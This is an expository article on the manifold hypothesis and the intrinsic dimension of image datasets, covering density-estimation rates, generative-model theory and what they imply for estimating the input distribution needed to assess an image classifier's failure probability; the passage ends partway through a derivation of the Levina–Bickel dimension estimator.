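# The Intrinsic Dimension of Image Datasets and the Feasibility of Estimating Their Distribution

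## The manifold hypothesis and why reliability claims need an input distribution

The manifold hypothesis is the claim that real data with many measured values, such as photographs, lie on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than there are values. A manifold is a curved surface of any dimension that looks flat up close, and its dimension is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Machine-learning researchers use the hypothesis to explain why neural networks can learn from images, and statisticians use it to argue that a moderate number of images may be enough to learn the probability distribution behind them. That argument matters to safety engineers because stating how often an image classifier will fail in service requires knowing something about the images it will receive there.

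### Pixel space

A digital colour photograph is a list of numbers. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, the list has 150,528 entries, with one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. The photograph is then a single point in a space with 150,528 axes, called pixel space. The number of axes, D, is the ambient dimension. With 256 brightness levels per entry, the number of possible images is more than 362,000 digits long. Almost none of these images show anything recognisable. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) ask the reader to imagine repeatedly drawing every pixel value at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image, which for all practical purposes never happens.

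Photographs vary in much more orderly ways. If a camera can photograph a rigid chair in an otherwise empty room from any position and at any orientation, three numbers fix the camera's position and three more fix its orientation, so six numbers determine the photograph as long as the light stays the same. A higher-resolution sensor raises D but doesn't change the six degrees of freedom. Varying the lighting adds a few more. *Investigating Image Manifolds of 3D Objects* (Beaudett, Liang and Srivastava, 2025) counts three dimensions for rotating an object and two for a single light source. It also notes that the set of all conceivable lighting conditions has infinitely many dimensions, and keeps the number small by allowing only one moving point light.

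*Visual Generalized Coordinates* (2015) proves that, for systems made of rigid pieces such as robot arms, the images form a manifold with as many dimensions as the system has degrees of freedom, provided that different configurations always look different. A plain white ball fails this condition because it looks the same however it is turned, so its three rotational degrees of freedom add nothing to the dimension. The degrees of freedom of the pose are therefore an upper bound on the dimension, and *Factorization of View-Object Manifolds for Joint Object Recognition and Pose Estimation* (2015) treats them as one.

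Some real datasets come close to this ideal. One standard test set consists of 698 grey images of a sculpted face, each 64 by 64 pixels. According to *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), researchers widely believe its intrinsic dimension is three, with two dimensions for the camera and one for the light. But most photographs are not this simple. Ten loose chairs already have sixty pose coordinates between them, and nobody can list all the coordinates for pictures of streets, dogs or kitchens. For such pictures, low dimension is a hypothesis that needs support from argument or measurement.

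### On a manifold, or near one

The strict form of the hypothesis is that the data lie exactly on an unknown manifold of dimension d inside pixel space, with d smaller than D. The loose form, which *Representation Learning* (2012) adopts, is that the data concentrate near such a manifold.

For raw photographs the strict form is almost certainly false, because the camera's sensor adds its own small random error to each pixel. *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation* (2024) points out that the hypothesis cannot hold for independent variables. A thousand photographs of the chair from one fixed position form a tiny cloud that extends along every axis, rather than a single point. The loose form allows for this spread. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) proves its results for data exactly on a manifold, then states that they carry over to data with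 some thickness around it, provided the noise level under study is well above that thickness.

"Near" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, supply one. They take the mean squared distance from a random data point to the manifold M,

$$\mathcal{L}(M,P)=\int \mathrm{dist}(x,M)^2\,dP(x),$$

where P is the distribution of the data, and ask whether some d-dimensional manifold brings it below a tolerance ε. The manifold must also have a volume of at most V and a reach of at least τ. The reach is the largest distance within which every point off the manifold has a single nearest point on it, so a lower limit on the reach stops the surface from bending too sharply or nearly touching itself. Their algorithm decides, up to constant factors, whether such a manifold exists, and the number of samples it needs depends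 on d, V, τ and ε and not on D.

Without the limits on volume and reach, the hypothesis is nearly empty, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite collection of points, so every dataset lies on a one-dimensional manifold. *Almost-Isometric Embeddings of Graphs into Riemannian Manifolds* (2026) shows that, for any finite set of points with distances between them, there is a smooth closed two-dimensional surface that reproduces those distances as accurately as one likes, provided the surface may be as complicated as necessary. A useful claim about images therefore has to be that they lie near a low-dimensional surface of limited size and complexity.

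The surface also may not need to be a manifold. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) argues that the manifold hypothesis is misnamed, because having low dimension and being a manifold are separate properties. Three lines that meet at a point, like the letter Y, are one-dimensional but do not form a manifold, because no neighbourhood of the junction looks like a piece of a line. A 999,999-dimensional sphere in a million-dimensional space is a manifold but is not low-dimensional. The number of images needed depends more on the surface's dimension than on whether it is a manifold.

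### Two informal arguments

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, call the manifold hypothesis controversial and repeat two observations in its favour from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2016 textbook. The first is that natural images have other natural images close to them, such as the same photograph shifted by a tenth of a pixel or with slightly higher contrast. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning*, a draft textbook chapter, equates the local dimension with the number of independent ways to slightly change a probable image into another probable image. The second observation is that random pixels do not form pictures, so the probability of natural images is concentrated in a tiny fraction of pixel space.

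Neither observation shows that the dimension is small. The existence of some harmless changes gives a lower bound on the dimension but no upper bound. Concentration doesn't give one either, because a set can have a tiny volume and still have full dimension. For example, the images in which every pixel value lies in the darker half of its range fill only $2^{-150{,}528}$ of pixel space. Random drawing would practically never hit this set, but its dimension is the full 150,528.

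The arguments give no reason to think that the harmless changes are few. The chair example does, because the physics of the scene generates the image from a short list of causes. Another reason is that, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues point out, programs can compress images a great deal without visible loss and can synthesize convincing ones from short codes. There is also direct evidence for very small pieces of images. A study of 3 by 3 pixel patches, which Fefferman and colleagues cite, found that these points in a nine-dimensional space lie approximately on a two-dimensional surface, a Klein bottle. It is not obvious how far this result extends from nine pixels to fifty thousand. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, still describe the validity of the hypothesis as a matter of debate.

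### Defining intrinsic dimension

Counting coordinates works for the chair, where one knows the coordinates. For other data a definition has to start from the distribution itself. The usual one, the pointwise dimension, looks at how much probability a small ball around an image contains, and at how quickly that amount shrinks with the ball. For points spread along a curve, halving the radius roughly halves the probability. On an ordinary surface it leaves a quarter, and in d dimensions $1/2^d$. For the chair under fixed light, with six degrees of freedom, a ball of half the radius holds one sixty-fourth of the probability. In the formula that Schulte and Rügamer use, with μ(B(x,r)) for the probability of the ball of radius r around the image x,

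$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to 0}\frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

If the probability behaves like a constant times $r^d$, the ratio tends to $d$. This dimension is defined at the point $x$, so it can differ between images and is called the local intrinsic dimension. Letting the dimension vary seems necessary, and Schulte and Rügamer describe a variant of the hypothesis in which the images of each class lie on a separate manifold with its own dimension.

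Taken literally, the limit does not give a useful dimension for digital photographs. Once the ball is smaller than the sensor noise, the noise spreads the images in all directions within it, and the ratio approaches D. Pope and colleagues use this effect deliberately. They add random noise from a cube of chosen dimension to every image in a dataset, which guarantees that the dataset has at least that dimension. At still smaller radii, the ball contains only one image, because pixel values come in 256 steps. That image has a fixed positive probability, so the ratio falls to zero. The chair's six dimensions appear only at radii larger than the noise and smaller than the bends of the surface. Any measured intrinsic dimension is therefore a dimension at some scale, even if the study does not name the scale.

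### Densities and the curse of dimensionality

The distribution of images is usually described by its density, a function that gives probability per unit of volume. Integrating the density over a region gives the probability that a random image falls in that region. Density estimation is the attempt to recover this function from a finite sample.

Estimating a distribution gets harder very quickly as the number of dimensions grows, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Pope and colleagues illustrate it with a cube in d dimensions, where taking one measurement at each corner requires $2^d$ measurements. That makes 64 for the chair's six pose coordinates and 256 with two more for a light source. For a cube in pixel space, the count has over 45,000 digits. An estimator that assumes no structure in the images would face the problem on the pixel-space scale. Low intrinsic dimension is attractive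 because, as Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues report from statistical theory, the intrinsic dimension d replaces the pixel-space dimension D in the exponent for a standard method of density estimation, even when the data only concentrate around a manifold.

If images lay exactly on a manifold, as the strict form of the hypothesis says, they would have no ordinary probability density. An ordinary density is probability per unit of pixel-space volume, and a surface has no volume in the space around it, just as a line has no area. Mathematicians instead measure probability per unit of length, area or higher-dimensional content along the manifold. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that fitting an ordinary density anyway makes numerical instability unavoidable in high ambient dimensions.

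### Generative models

Generative models are neural networks that learn from a set of images to produce new ones like them. A variational autoencoder, or VAE, has an encoder that compresses each image into a short code and a decoder that turns codes back into images. Decoding a random code gives a new image. *The Manifold Perspective on Representation Learning* describes a VAE for photographs of one face that used codes of only two numbers. One number varied with the angle of the head and the other with emotional expression. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, has a generator that turns random numbers into images, and trains it against a second network that learns to distinguish the generator's images from real photographs.

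In both families, every pixel value is a function of the d numbers in the code, as *Blind Image Restoration via Merging the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) explains. The space of codes is called the latent space. The code is usually shorter than the list of pixels, in which case the generated images have low dimension by construction. Their realism therefore gives the hypothesis some support but does not test it directly.

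Diffusion models have no such built-in limit. They learn to remove noise from images at many noise levels, then generate a picture by starting from pure noise and removing it. Some work in pixel space and others in the latent space of an autoencoder. A related one-step generator provides more telling evidence. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) compares two versions of the same network, one that predicts the clean image and one that predicts a quantity that still contains noise. Both work on small images, which the network handles in patches of 48 numbers. On larger images, with patches of 768 numbers, the version that predicts the clean image still works, but the other fails completely. We would expect this if clean images occupied a thin region of the space and noisy images occupied all of it. However, the result doesn't show how thin the region is, and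 other regularities in clean images could also make them easier to predict.

### Failure probability and the operational profile

Software engineers have long held that reliability depends on use. A program with a fault in a function that nobody calls may run for years without failing. They therefore describe how a system will be used by its operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs it meets. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, carry the idea over to image classifiers. They write the probability of misclassification on a random input as

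$$\lambda=\int I(x)\,Op(x)\,dx,$$

where I(x) is 1 if the classifier gets the image x wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and Op(x) is the density of the operational profile at x. In their longer follow-up, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, read λ as a long-run frequency: the share of failures in an endless sequence of independent inputs from the profile.

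The weighting can change λ a great deal. Suppose a classifier must recognise the chair, and errs on 20% of views from steeply above and on 0.1% of all others. On a floor robot that sees the chair from above in 1% of its images, λ is about 0.3%. For the same classifier on a ceiling camera that sees the chair from above in 90% of its images, λ is 18%. Zhao and colleagues found a smaller effect on a toy problem with two numbers per input. They divided the input square into small cells and got an average error of 0.0030 when they counted each cell equally, but 0.0049 when they weighted the cells by the estimated profile. The weighted error was higher because the boundary between the classes, where errors cluster, ran through the part of the square where inputs were most common.

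Test accuracy also depends on the input distribution. The share of errors on a test set estimates λ only if the test images are drawn at random from the operational profile, and Zhao and colleagues doubt that they usually are. Developers tend to collect a balanced set, with plenty of examples of every category, because they do not yet know how often each category will occur.

Dong and colleagues place λ inside a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a defined operating environment. Fault-tree analysis, which traces how component failures combine into accidents, turns a safety target for the whole vehicle or robot into a maximum λ for its image classifier. An error in the assumed profile therefore affects the estimate of λ and, through it, the safety claim for the whole system.

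Some methods of supporting a claim about λ assume more than others. At a minimum, testers must be able to draw images at random from the profile. Zhao, Dong and their colleagues also need an estimate of Op itself, because they want to combine tests of how the classifier behaves in small regions around known images, and must know how probable each region is. They list constructing an accurate profile in a high-dimensional input space as one of the open difficulties of their approach.

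The manifold hypothesis does not by itself remove this difficulty. Even if images have low intrinsic dimension, and the number of images needed to estimate their distribution depends on that dimension and not on the number of pixels, it does not follow that a dataset of feasible size is enough to estimate the operational profile. The intrinsic dimension enters the number of images needed as an exponent, so it can be tiny beside 150,528 and still make that number very large. Pope and colleagues put the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, between 26 and 43, and a cube with that many dimensions has between 67 million and 8.8 trillion corners.

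## What statistical theory says about sample size and dimension

The corners of a cube give only a rough idea of how the number of images needed grows with dimension. Statisticians have worked out how quickly the error of the best possible density estimation method falls as the sample grows. The rate depends on the dimension, the smoothness of the density and the measure of error.

### Kernel density estimation

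The simplest way to estimate a density at a point x is to count the sample points within some radius h of x, then divide by the sample size n and by the volume of the ball. A kernel density estimator does the same with soft edges, giving more weight to the points nearest x. In D dimensions it is

$$\hat f_h(x)=\frac{1}{n h^{D}}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K\!\left(\frac{x-X_i}{h}\right),$$

where the $X_i$ are the sampled images and the kernel K is a fixed function, usually shaped like a bump, that integrates to one. The radius h is the bandwidth, and choosing it means trading one kind of error against another.

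The estimator averages the density over the whole ball, which biases its estimate at x. The size of the bias depends on the smoothness s, roughly the number of bounded derivatives the density has. With two derivatives, the density near x is a constant plus a linear part and a remainder of order $h^2$. The linear part averages to zero because the ball is symmetric, which leaves a bias of order $h^2$. With more derivatives, the bias can be as small as $h^s$, but the kernel then has to take negative values in places.

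The other error comes from chance. On average the ball contains about $nh^D$ sample points, up to a constant, and that count fluctuates by roughly its square root. The relative fluctuation is therefore about $1/\sqrt{nh^D}$, and the total is

$$\text{error}\approx h^{s}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n h^{D}}}.$$

A wide ball blurs too much and a narrow one holds too few points. The two terms are equal at $h=n^{-1/(2s+D)}$, and putting this bandwidth back into the formula gives a root-mean-square error of order

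$$n^{-s/(2s+D)}.$$

No estimator can improve on this rate in general. *Density estimation on an unknown submanifold* (Berenfeld and Hoffmann, 2019) cites it as the classical minimax rate, which is the best rate any estimator can achieve on the density that is worst for it. To see why, suppose we divide the space into cells of width $h$ and add or remove a small bump in the density in each. A bump that narrow can't be taller than about $h^s$ without breaking the limit on the derivatives. With $nh^D$ sample points per cell, a change smaller than $1/\sqrt{nh^D}$ can't be distinguished from chance fluctuations. At the bandwidth above, the bumps are just small enough to go undetected, so every method gets many cells wrong by about $h^s$.

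This rate makes estimating the density in pixel space infeasible. Halving the error requires $2^{2+D/s}$ times as many images. For color photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and a density with two derivatives, that multiplier has 22,658 digits.

### When the data lie on a surface

The dimension of pixel space affected this calculation only through the number of sample points in the ball. If the images lie on a surface of dimension d, that number is of order $nh^d$. The fluctuation is then $1/\sqrt{nh^d}$, and the same balancing gives an error of order $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. For the chair, with d = 6 and s = 2, halving the error takes 32 times as many photographs.

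The estimator must also divide by $h^d$ instead of $h^D$. Otherwise, because the distribution has no density in pixel space, the estimator's value at a point on the surface grows like $h^{-(D-d)}$ as the bandwidth $h$ shrinks, while its value everywhere else goes to zero. The corrected estimator converges to a density over the surface.

Berenfeld and Hoffmann trace the hope of replacing D with something smaller to a 1982 conjecture by Stone. By their account, Pelletier (2005) studied a kernel estimator that measures distances along a known surface and corrects for its curvature. Ozakin and Gray (2009) used the simpler estimator above for data of known dimension and a density with two derivatives. Berenfeld and Hoffmann assume that both the surface and its dimension are unknown. They estimate the dimension near x from the sample, put it into the formula, and prove that nothing else about the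 surface has to be learned. Their estimator attains $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$, which is the best possible rate as long as the surface is at least as smooth as the density. If the surface is less smooth, its smoothness replaces s in their guarantee. They also need a lower limit on the reach, since otherwise the surface could fold so tightly that its dimension could not be determined from any sample.

In theory, the dimension is easier to learn than the distribution. Kim, Rinaldo and Wasserman (2016), in *Minimax Rates for Estimating the Dimension of a Manifold*, prove that the chance of picking the wrong dimension can fall faster than exponentially, roughly like $n^{-n/(D-1)}$. Constants aside, this bound is about $10^{-40}$ for a million photographs of 224 by 224 pixels, but about one half for ten thousand, which is too weak to be useful. The result also assumes well-behaved surfaces and no sensor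 noise. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, point out that with enough samples, such noise drives every consistent estimate of the dimension up to D.

### What counts as a small error

The rate for densities on a surface describes the error at a single point already known to lie on the surface. Assessing reliability requires an estimate of the whole distribution, and the error of that estimate can be measured in several ways, which behave very differently.

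The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set. It suits estimating failure probability because the images a classifier gets wrong form a set. If the estimated profile is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation, the failure probability λ computed from it is within 0.001 of the true value for every classifier.

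Nobody can guarantee a small total variation distance when the surface is unknown. Divol (2021), in *Measure estimation on manifolds*, proves that the worst-case error then stays above a positive constant however many images one collects. The same holds for other standard measures of error, including the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is because two surfaces can be extremely close without overlapping. For example, the uniform distributions on two concentric circles of radius 1 and 1.001 have a total variation distance of 1, the largest possible value, because the first circle has probability one under one distribution and zero under the other. Diffusion models have the same problem. Their theory usually compares the output with a slightly noisy version of the data, and Mirafzali and Marinescu (2026), in *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models*, note that for data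 on a set of zero volume, the total variation distance to the data themselves equals 1.

Divol therefore uses the Wasserstein distance. If one distribution is a pile of sand and the other is the shape the pile should have, the Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to form that shape. For the two circles, it is 0.001. If a function changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between images, its averages under the two distributions differ by at most the Wasserstein distance.

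The raw sample, taken as an estimate of the distribution that it came from, has a Wasserstein error of order $n^{-1/d}$ for d of at least three. It needs no smoothness to do this. The n images divide the surface into about n patches, each roughly $n^{-1/d}$ across, and the probability in a patch has to travel about that far to reach the nearest sample point. A smooth density allows a better estimate. Divol first reconstructs the surface from the sample and then applies a kernel estimator on it. Both the blur and the fluctuation shrink by an extra factor of h, because misplaced probability only has to move about the width of the ball, and the best error becomes

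$$n^{-(s+1)/(2s+d)}.$$

Knowing the surface would not improve this rate. The method also works when the data lie near the surface rather than on it, since a sufficiently small displacement γ perpendicular to the surface adds only an error of order γ.

But a small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee an accurate λ. The function that is 1 where the classifier fails and 0 elsewhere is discontinuous at the boundary of the failure region, so moving some probability a tiny distance across that boundary can change λ substantially.

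Maximum mean discrepancy is even easier to make small. It assigns every image a feature vector, often with infinitely many entries, and measures the distance between the average vectors of the two distributions. If no vector is longer than one unit, the average over n independent images differs from the true average by at most $1/\sqrt n$ in root mean square, because the variance of an average of n independent terms is one nth of the variance of each. This bound does not depend on d or D. It applies to averages of functions built from the features, and these functions are very smooth for common choices of features.

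The smoothness of those functions explains the fast rate. Block and colleagues take all functions with β bounded derivatives and compare each function's average over the raw sample with its average under the true distribution. The largest difference is of order $n^{-\beta/d}$ if β is less than d/2, and of order $n^{-1/2}$ if β is greater. The Wasserstein distance corresponds to β = 1. Other estimators can do better than the raw sample, and *Integral Probability Metrics on submanifolds* (2024) credits Tang and Yang with one that attains the optimal rate, up to logarithmic factors, on an unknown surface for any fixed smoothness of the test functions.

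A smooth measure of the distance between two distributions can be tiny even when a classifier's failure probability differs greatly between them. Suppose that inputs fall on a circular track of length 1, spread evenly under one distribution and with density $1+\cos(200\pi x)$, which has 100 equal waves, under the other. The total variation distance is 0.32, and a classifier that fails exactly where the second density exceeds 1 has a failure probability of 50% under the first distribution and 82% under the second. But the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001, and the maximum mean discrepancy, with a Gaussian kernel a tenth of the track wide, is below $10^{-400}$. Real failure regions are unlikely to line up with the density this neatly, but small values of the last two measures don't rule it out.

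### How much more data halves the error

Halving an error of order $n^{-a}$ requires $2^{1/a}$ times as many images, which is $2^{2+d/s}$ times as many for the density error. The middle rows of the table use the two ends of the range of intrinsic dimensions that Pope and colleagues measured for ImageNet, and the outer rows use dimensions below and above that range.

| Intrinsic dimension d | Density error, s = 2 | Density error, s = d | Wasserstein distance, no smoothness | Wasserstein distance, s = 2 | Maximum mean discrepancy |
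|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 256 | 8 | 4,096 | 40 | 4 |
| 26 | 32,768 | 8 | 67 million | 1,024 | 4 |
| 43 | 12 million | 8 | 8.8 trillion | 52,000 | 4 |
| 130 | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 | 1.4 × 10³⁹ | 28 trillion | 4 |

The figures in the density columns apply only if one already knows a point on the surface at which to estimate the density. The columns also measure different quantities, so a smaller number in one column does not mean a better estimate.

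For a density with two derivatives, halving the error takes about 33,000 times as much data if the measured dimension is 26, and about 12 million times as much if it is 43. A developer with a million images would need 33 billion in the first case and 12 trillion in the second. Each further halving multiplies the amount of data needed by the same factor again.

At these dimensions, local averaging is no longer local. With a million images, d = 26 and s = 2, the best bandwidth is $n^{-1/30}$, or 0.63 in units where the surface is about one unit across. A ball of this radius covers most of the surface's width, yet by the same formula it contains only about six images. If the rate held from the first image, a million images would reduce the error to 40% of its starting value.

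A sufficiently smooth density can offset the effect of high dimension. If the density has as many bounded derivatives as the surface has dimensions, halving the error takes eight times as much data, whatever the dimension. For still smoother densities, the multiplier gets close to four, the same as for estimating an ordinary average. High dimension alone therefore does not make estimation infeasible, and a reliability argument could in principle assume high smoothness.

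But it would be a strong assumption. For ImageNet, the density would need at least 26 bounded derivatives in every direction along the surface, and the results for unknown surfaces require the surface to be about as smooth as the density. A sample can't confirm this smoothness, because the bumps in the lower-bound argument are too small to detect. Even simple drawings may need changes to be smooth enough. *The Data Manifold under the Microscope* (Koulakis and Seibold, 2026) studies small images of squares, ellipses and hearts that vary in position, size and orientation. Its calculations of curvature and volume assume a few derivatives, so Koulakis and Seibold had to redraw the images with better anti-aliasing, which softens the jagged edges that pixels give to shapes.

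### Constants and absolute sample sizes

A rate gives the relative improvement from more data, but not the number of images needed for an error of, say, 1%. That number depends on the constant in front of the rate, which depends on the volume, curvature and reach of the surface and on the bounds on the density. Koulakis and Seibold observe that nobody can check these quantities for realistic data, since the process that generated the images is unknown and even the intrinsic dimension is uncertain. If the constant is small enough, the existing sample already suffices, but if it is large, the multipliers in the table apply to an initial error that is too large to be useful.

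Koulakis and Seibold built image sets of known dimension by varying drawn shapes along one to four dimensions and photographs of 20 objects along three, sampling every combination on a fine grid. They fitted surfaces to samples of different sizes and measured the largest gap between the true surface and the fitted one. In published theory, for sample size $n$ and dimension $d$, the error for this task falls at a rate of about $n^{-1/d}$ for methods that fit flat patches, and the minimax rate under a particular noise model is $n^{-2/(2+d)}$. The measured errors fell at a rate closer to $n^{-1/d}$, as expected, since their main method fits flat patches. The error of a variational autoencoder fell at about that rate or more slowly. The theoretical exponents therefore had some predictive value at low dimension, but the constants had none, because the researchers chose them afterwards to make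 the theoretical curves enclose the measured ones. Their approach is limited to about four or five dimensions, far below the estimated dimension of ImageNet.

A theoretical rate may also not apply yet at the sample sizes people have. Block and colleagues took pairs of samples of handwritten sevens, with 32 to 2,048 images in each, and calculated the Wasserstein distance between them. Once the rate applies, the results should form a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. They did not with ordinary distances between images, but they came much closer with distances measured approximately along the surface. In their theorem on estimating the dimension, the number of images required includes the term $\tau^{-d}$, where τ is the reach, so halving the reach of a 26-dimensional surface multiplies that term by about 67 million.

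### Testing the hypothesis itself

Everything above assumes that the images lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, and checking this assumption also takes data. Narayanan and Mitter had already bounded the number of samples needed to fit a surface of limited dimension, volume and curvature, according to *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018). For their test of whether some surface comes within a mean squared distance ε of the data, Fefferman and colleagues give the order of the sample size as

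$$n=\frac{N\ln^4(N/\varepsilon)+\ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2},\qquad N=V\left(\frac{1}{\tau^{d}}+\frac{1}{(\varepsilon\tau)^{d/2}}\right),$$

where V and τ are the limits on volume and reach, as before, and δ is the accepted chance of a wrong answer. The data are scaled to fit in a ball of radius one. Here N is roughly the number of small flat pieces needed to cover the surface. Here too, d is an exponent. When ε is smaller than τ, the second term in N dominates. Leaving logarithms aside, halving ε then multiplies the sample size by $2^{2+d/2}$, the same factor as for the density error at s = 2. This formula is an upper bound, so a better test might need fewer images.

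Computation is another obstacle. The algorithm proves that the question has an answer in principle, but nobody could run it on a large collection of photographs because the number of arithmetic operations grows exponentially with n.

Even finding a smooth surface near the data would not establish that they lie exactly on a manifold, because sets with branches, edges or some thickness can lie just as close to such a surface. *Manifold Hypothesis* (Choi, 2026) develops a procedure that looks for a smooth surface near noisy data and either certifies a bound on the distance or abstains. The procedure relies on several noisy measurements of each underlying point. To cover every point that the distribution can produce, it also needs an outside assumption about how little probability a small ball around such a point can contain, which can't be verified from the data. Without that assumption, the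 certificate covers only most of the probability, checked on held-out data.

### Rates for generative models

Kernel estimators are easy to analyse, but researchers rarely use them to model photographs. Since 2023, a series of papers has shown that the neural networks used in practice can also attain rates governed by d. For GANs, such results go back further. Some early bounds contained the dimension of pixel space, which Schreuder and colleagues removed in 2020, but only under restrictive assumptions about how the data are generated. Block and colleagues later proved that a GAN trained to minimise the Wasserstein distance attains $n^{-1/d}$.

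*Intrinsic Wasserstein Rates for Score-Based Generative Models on Smooth Manifolds* (Fu, Suzuki and colleagues, 2026) compares the main results for diffusion models. Early results covered flat surfaces. In 2024, Tang and Yang extended the theory to curved surfaces and obtained a Wasserstein error of $n^{-(s+1)/(2s+d)}$ up to logarithmic factors, which matches Divol's optimum. Their bound also contains a factor of $e^D$, which has more than 65,000 digits for photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Azangulov and colleagues used a method that first builds simple local models of the surface. This reduced the factor to about $\sqrt D$, or 388 for the same photographs, but the rate is very slightly slower.

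Fu and colleagues treat a single network without that preparatory step and keep the exact exponent. Their factor is D raised to a power proportional to d. If that power were exactly d, the factor would be about $10^{135}$ at d = 26. Proofs like this are not designed to give tight constants, so the true factor could be far smaller. Still, even though the rate does not depend on the ambient dimension, the bound may be too large to be useful at any sample size a developer could reach. The proof also requires the density to stay above some positive minimum everywhere on the surface. The bound grows as that minimum falls, so an operational profile with very rare inputs would make it large.

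Other results do not assume smoothness. Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026), in *Generalization Properties of Score-matching Diffusion Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, assume neither a manifold nor a density. They prove a Wasserstein rate of about $n^{-1/d}$, where d is defined using the number of small balls needed to cover most of the probability. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026), by the same researchers, extends this to flow matching, a related method in which a network learns the velocities that carry random noise to images. Earlier guarantees for flow matching had rates such as $n^{-1/(D+5)}$.

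This is a large improvement, but the raw sample also converges at the rate $n^{-1/d}$, so a program that returned stored training images at random would satisfy the same kind of bound. The guarantee therefore does not show that the model has learned anything about the distribution beyond its training set. The faster rates for smooth densities do show this, if their assumptions hold. Both kinds of result also assume that training finds the best network of a suitable size, which ordinary training does not ensure.

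Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett also ran an experiment in which they set all but 10 or all but 100 of an image generator's 128 inputs to zero, producing pictures of basenji dogs, soap bubbles and goldfish with at most 10 or 100 dimensions. They then trained diffusion models on 1,000 to 10,000 of these pictures, reduced to 28 by 28 pixels. The models trained on the 10-dimensional pictures consistently scored better on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the features that a standard network extracts from real and generated images. The gap widened slightly as the number of training pictures grew. These results fit the theory, but only loosely, because pictures made from ten inputs are less varied, which could make them easier to imitate at any sample size, and two values of d are too few to test an exponent.

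Generating convincing images may require learning much less than the full distribution. According to *Manifold Generalization Provably Proceeds Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), a diffusion model with only a coarse approximation of the ideal denoiser can approach a substitute distribution at nearly $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which an ordinary average converges. The substitute lies close to the surface, and its density stays within a constant factor of the true one. *When Scores Learn Geometry* (2025) likewise finds separate error rates for locating the surface and for learning the density on it. A constant factor matters for λ, because if the substitute density can be three times too high or too low, so can the failure probability computed from it.

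### The worst case and the actual distribution

A minimax rate for a class of distributions implies that every method does badly on some density in the class, such as one of the bumpy densities above. The density of photographs may not be one of these difficult cases. Fefferman and colleagues call their approach a "worst case" view, meaning that it uses no prior information about how the data arose.

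Such information can greatly reduce the number of photographs needed. Suppose the chair's six pose coordinates vary independently and we can read them off each photograph. Their joint density is then a product of six one-dimensional densities. If each of these has two derivatives, halving the error takes about 5.7 times as many photographs instead of 32, although the intrinsic dimension is still six. Photographs in general may have less obvious structure that helps in the same way, and several theories propose what it might be.

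Some estimators adapt automatically to a favourable density. Berenfeld and Hoffmann's rule for choosing the bandwidth from the data attains nearly the right rate and does not require s or d in advance. However, the user still does not learn which rate applies. A sample too small to reveal fine bumps in the density cannot rule them out either, so the estimate may be excellent without anyone being able to show it. To state an error bound, an assessor must therefore assume a class of densities and take the worst case over that class.

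## Dimension measured from distances between images

The theoretical rates depend on the intrinsic dimension d, so applying them to photographs requires measuring d first. Most published measurements use only the distances between images, defined as the square root of the sum of squared pixel differences. The number of neighbours within a given distance of an image grows faster with that distance when d is higher, and the estimators use this growth to estimate d.

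### Counting neighbours in a growing ball

If the density is roughly constant near an image x and the surface is roughly flat there, the expected number of other images within distance t of x is about $c\,t^d$, where d is the intrinsic dimension and c depends on the sample size and the density. Levina and Bickel (2004), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension*, model these neighbours as a Poisson process, the standard model for points scattered independently at random. As t grows, new neighbours come within distance t of x at the rate $\lambda(t)=c\,d\,t^{d-1}$, the derivative of the expected count.

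Suppose that a ball of radius R contains N neighbours at distances $T_1,\dots,T_N$. The logarithm of the likelihood of this outcome is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\lambda(T_j)-\int_0^R\lambda(t)\,dt=N\log(c\,d)+(d-1)\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log T_j-c\,R^d.$$

The maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) is the pair of values c and d that makes this as large as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives $c=N/R^d$, so the expected count equals the observed one. Setting the derivative with respect to d to zero and substituting this c gives

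$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{R}{T_j}.$$

The density cancels out of the estimate. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so most neighbours are nearly R away, which makes the logarithms small and the estimate large.

In practice it is easier to fix the number of neighbours k than the radius. The distance to the kth neighbour then serves as R, which leaves k − 1 neighbours inside. The average logarithm is

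$$m_k(x)=\frac{1}{k-1}\left(\log\frac{T_k}{T_1}+\log\frac{T_k}{T_2}+\dots+\log\frac{T_k}{T_{k-1}}\right),$$

and the estimate at x is $1/m_k(x)$.

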